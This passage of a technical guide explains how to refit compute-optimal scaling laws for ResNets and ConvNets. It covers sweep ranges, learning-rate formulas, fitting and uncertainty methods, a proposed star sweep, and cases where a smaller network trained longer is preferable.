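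Published exponents for ResNets range from 0.3 to 0.66. If the true value lies in that range, an exponent of 0.45 gives a model size that is off by at most a factor of 2.6 after a 100-fold increase in compute. It is therefore sensible to measure the best size at the starting budget and borrow an exponent of 0.4 to 0.5 for a single training run at up to 100 times that budget. Refitting the exponent makes more sense for larger increases, or when several training runs will use the result.

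Small refits can also take very little compute. Bryant and Liu obtained all their CIFAR-100 results in about 14 GPU-hours on Nvidia A10G chips.

### Setting up the sweep

Refitting the scaling law starts with choosing how to measure compute. FLOPs suit a result that other people will use on other hardware. Hours on the target chip are better for planning one's own training runs, especially if the network has depthwise convolutions. Timing a few hundred training steps for each candidate network gives an estimate of how many images it can process in the allotted hours.

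The candidates should also follow one scaling rule, such as keeping the image size and the ratio of blocks among the stages fixed. Otherwise, two networks of the same size could differ in accuracy for reasons unrelated to size.

The sweep of network sizes at each budget should extend at least fourfold in each direction from the expected optimum, because loss changes little near the minimum. Under the same illustrative law, a network twice or half the optimal size has a reducible loss only 3% above the minimum, a difference that variation between random seeds can hide. The excess is 12% at four times or a quarter of the optimal size, and 28% at eight times or an eighth. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a particle-physics study, reports IsoFLOP curves so flat that the researchers had to add a smaller model to the sweep.

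Czech and colleagues simulated fits in which the range of model sizes tested was off-centre. If the range is off by the same factor at every budget, the fitted exponent is still right and only the constant is wrong. If it drifts from correct at the smallest budget to three times too high at the largest, the exponent is also wrong, and the error grows with extrapolation. Testing the same seven ResNets at every budget, for instance, can easily cause such drift. It is safer to run the smallest budget first, find the size that minimises loss, and centre the next range on a size scaled up from there.

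The runs also need to cover a wide range of ratios between data and model size. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that if data grows in strict proportion to model size across all runs, they can't determine one combination of the law's constants. IsoFLOP sweeps avoid this problem because they train larger models on less data at each compute budget. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* tested the effect on language models by refitting the law without any of the runs on one side of the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At large budgets, the optimal ratio moved to the side with the remaining runs.

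### Learning rates and schedules

The survey *(Mis)Fitting* reports that tuning the learning rate at every model size, which is the usual advice, made the fitted scaling law less stable than using one fixed rate. The tested rates were up to a factor of 2 apart, so each model probably missed its best rate by a different amount, which would add noise to the fit. The survey recommends a fixed rate or one set by a formula.

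Using one fixed learning rate for all network sizes is risky. If the rate suits large networks better than small ones, the results may follow a smooth curve with the wrong exponent. Porian and colleagues corrected this distortion in language models by tuning the training settings for each size. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), on networks for particle physics, reports that the best network size grew as C^0.49, where C is training compute, once the researchers adjusted the training settings with scale and used more data.

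A formula avoids both problems. One tunes the rate carefully at a few sizes and training lengths, fits a smooth curve through the best values, and uses that curve for every run. Bryant and Liu did a simple version of this for their ResNets, tuning the rate at a base width of 32 channels and setting it to 0.1·√(32/w) for a network of base width w. Their formula ignores training length, which also matters according to the NFNet results, so a sweep over a wide range of lengths needs a term for length too.

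The learning-rate schedule for each run should be as long as the run itself, as in the IsoFLOP runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, so that short training does not look worse than it is.

Branching from one long run gives several training lengths with less compute than separate runs. Bryant and Liu kept the learning rate constant in a long run and branched off five times, lowering the rate over the last 20% of each training length. The five lengths were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, from a tenth of the full length to all of it. Training them separately would take 2.2 times the compute of the longest run, while branching takes about 1.2 times.

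Advice is mixed on whether to include losses from unfinished runs when fitting a scaling law. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) cites a finding by Choshen and colleagues that including them makes estimates substantially more accurate. In the tests for *(Mis)Fitting*, including them sometimes stabilized the fit, but not reliably. These losses may help predict the loss of a larger run on the same schedule, but losses from completed schedules are safer for choosing between a large network and a long run.

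### Fitting the law

Fitting a parabola to each IsoFLOP curve is simple but makes poor use of the data. In simulations by Czech and colleagues with ideal conditions and realistic noise, exponents estimated from parabolas had about eight times the variance of those estimated by fitting the whole law at once.

Fitting all five constants in the law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β together has a reputation for being unstable, and *(Mis)Fitting* recommends fitting fewer at a time. Czech and colleagues search only over α and β, for example by starting from a 32×32 grid of values and refining the best pair. For any given α and β, the law is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds those three exactly. In a deliberately difficult simulation, the worst error in the model-size exponent was 34% with this method, 44% with the original procedure of Hoffmann and colleagues, and 716% with parabolas.

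Fitting both ways is useful because a disagreement points to a problem in the sweep. Czech and colleagues removed points far from the centre of each curve, then dropped any budget that had fewer than six points left or whose curve did not clearly bend upwards. On the Llama 3 data, the two methods then gave nearly identical allocations.

For a ResNet, M (the training FLOPs per image) can replace N. If the runs repeat their images many times, the fit needs the eight-constant law, which includes an overfitting penalty. Bryant and Liu explain that estimating the extra constants requires training networks of several sizes on small subsets of the data.

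### Testing the fit and reporting its uncertainty

The largest runs should be left out of the fit and used to test it. *Ambiguous Fits* does this with a public set of language models, fitting only the 81 IsoFLOP runs and holding out the larger ones. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a language model trained with 8 times the compute of the largest fitted run reached a loss slightly below the prediction. The example above extrapolates 100-fold, whereas *Small-Scale Experiments* found its fits reliable over one order of magnitude, so the test runs should be as close to the final budget as is practical.

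Correctly predicting the loss of one large run is weak evidence that the network was the best size, because a network 1.6 times too small would have almost the same loss. A better test is to compare three runs that use the same amount of compute, one with a network of the predicted best size, one with a network four times smaller and one with a network four times larger. If the middle network does not have clearly the lowest loss, or if the other two have very different losses, the predicted best size is probably inaccurate.

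*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also recommends repeating runs with different random seeds and looking for trends in the residuals, the differences between measured and fitted losses. If the fitted loss is too low for the largest networks and too high for mid-sized ones, the curve is bending and a straight extrapolation will be wrong. Another quick check is to refit without the smallest budget, because *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that the fitted constants nearly always depended on the range of data included.

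The usual way to get an interval is to resample the runs at random, refit, and repeat, as Bryant and Liu did 200 times. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from a published plot and found an interval about 0.045 wide for the model-size exponent, whereas the original paper had reported about 0.001. An error of half the 0.045 width changes the predicted size by 11% after a 100-fold increase in compute, which is harmless, but a sweep of 28 runs will usually give an interval wider than 0.045.

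Resampling does not show whether the formula itself is wrong, and it can miss sets of constants that fit almost as well but extrapolate differently. *Ambiguous Fits* addresses the second problem by finding the best possible fit and then bounding the predictions of all fits within a small tolerance of it. Someone choosing a network could use the same method to report a range of best sizes.

Anyone who publishes the result should include the individual losses, how they counted size and compute, and the fitting code. Of the 51 papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting*, only 28 describe how the researchers fitted their curves, and 17 provide scores or trained models.

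### A star sweep for ConvNets

The procedure so far finds the best size along one growth path. To find the path itself, one could adapt the star sweep that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used for ViTs. The sweep varies one dimension at a time around a large network. The version below is an untested proposal for a ConvNet with ConvNeXt-style blocks.

| Dimension | How to vary it | Effect of doubling it on compute per image |
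|---|---|---|
| Depth | blocks in every stage, in a fixed ratio such as 1:1:3:1 | 2 times |
| Width | one multiplier for the channels at the ends of all blocks | 2 times |
| Middle of each block | one multiplier for the middle channels of all blocks | 2 times |
| Image side | size of the training images | 4 times |

The expansion ratio needs no separate sweep because it is the middle dimension divided by the width. A ResNet-50 block has its 3×3 convolution in the middle, so widening the middle dimension increases compute faster than the table shows.

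Varying each of the four dimensions separately, with six values per dimension and three training lengths, takes 72 runs. As in the ViT study, the large central network would be left out of the fit and used to test its predictions. Each dimension gets its own growth exponent s. Finding a good small starting shape takes a separate grid of runs that use little compute. A grid of every combination would need 256 networks with four values per dimension, so three values, which need 81 networks, are more realistic.

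A ConvNet sweep could avoid the ViT recipe's equal split of compute growth among the dimensions by taking the overall growth rate from the IsoFLOP curves. If the best compute per image grows as C^m, each dimension would grow as C^(λs), with

λ = m/(s_depth + s_width + s_middle + 2·s_side)

The 2 appears because compute rises with the square of the image side. Suppose, for example, that a ConvNet had the ViT exponents (0.45, 0.22 and 0.60), a fixed image size and m = 0.5. Then λ = 0.5/1.27 = 0.39, and with ten times the compute, the network would have 1.50 times the depth, 1.22 times the width and 1.72 times the middle dimension. Together, these increases would raise compute per image 3.2-fold, which matches C^0.5.

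A power law is more likely to fit poorly for image size than for the other three dimensions, because larger images stop helping once they reach the resolution of the original photographs. Repeating the other three sweeps at two fixed image sizes would be more reliable than fitting a power law to image size, and would show whether the exponents depend on resolution.

The division of blocks among stages also needs a separate test. After the sweep, one could compare three or four ratios at equal compute, including one that puts more blocks in the second and third stages, as ResNet-RS does.

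A star sweep is poorly suited to anyone limited to ImageNet. It relies on a central network so large that only the dimension under study limits performance. When trained on repeated images, such a network may overfit, and shrinking a dimension could then improve the result. For a new task, Bello and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of training a small set of networks with different depths, widths and image sizes for the full number of epochs to see which changes help. They also warn against starting from a single network, because its proportions may be poor.

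### When the training optimum is the wrong target

The compute-optimal network has the lowest loss for its training budget, but it isn't always the best choice. The most common exception is when the network will process a very large number of images after training. A smaller network trained for longer can reach the same loss and uses less compute per image.

The illustrative law shows when a smaller network saves compute overall. Halving the optimal network raises its size penalty from 0.50R to 0.64R, so the data penalty must fall from 0.50R to 0.36R to keep the loss the same. That takes (0.50/0.36)^(1/0.35) ≈ 2.5 times as many images, which raises training compute by 25%. The smaller network then needs half as much compute to process each image in use. Since a forward pass needs about a third of the compute of a training step on the same image, the smaller network uses less compute overall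 once it has processed more than about 1.5 times as many images as the compute-optimal run trained on. If that run used 100 million images, the threshold is about 150 million.

Shrinking the network further soon requires much more data and compute. A network a third of the optimal size needs about six times the images and twice the training compute to reach the same loss, and one less than about a seventh of the optimal size can never reach it. The calculation assumes that the additional images are new. With a fixed dataset, they are repeats, and the smaller network may stop improving before it reaches that loss.

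Fine-tuning favoured slightly larger NFNets, but Hoffmann and colleagues note that a smaller model takes less compute to fine-tune, and the savings add up for someone who adapts one network to dozens of tasks. The practical answer is to fine-tune the two or three networks nearest the minimum of the IsoFLOP curve and choose among them by final score.

The same applies to detection and segmentation. Bello and colleagues say they are unsure whether their scaling advice holds for tasks that need larger images, and SoViT-400m/14 lost most of its advantage on segmentation. Bello and colleagues' transfer results also suggest that extra width is more useful than ImageNet accuracy implies. When they pre-trained a ResNet-152 at normal and double width for 400 epochs, the wide version was better by 1.0 to 1.9 points on all five transfer tasks, which included detection, segmentation and depth estimation.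 However, the wide version also used about four times the compute.

If images or labels cost money, the budget has to cover data as well as compute. Bryant and Liu show how to find the cheapest combination by pricing each new example and each FLOP. In their worked example, which uses a language model and partly invented constants, data becomes 1,000 times more expensive relative to compute while total spending stays the same. The best dataset shrinks from 120 billion to 0.86 billion tokens and the best model from 4.4 billion to 0.21 billion parameters, while the number of epochs rises from about 3 to 1,250. These numbers don't apply to ResNets, but when labels are expensive, as in medical imaging, it is probably still best to train a smaller network for many more epochs.
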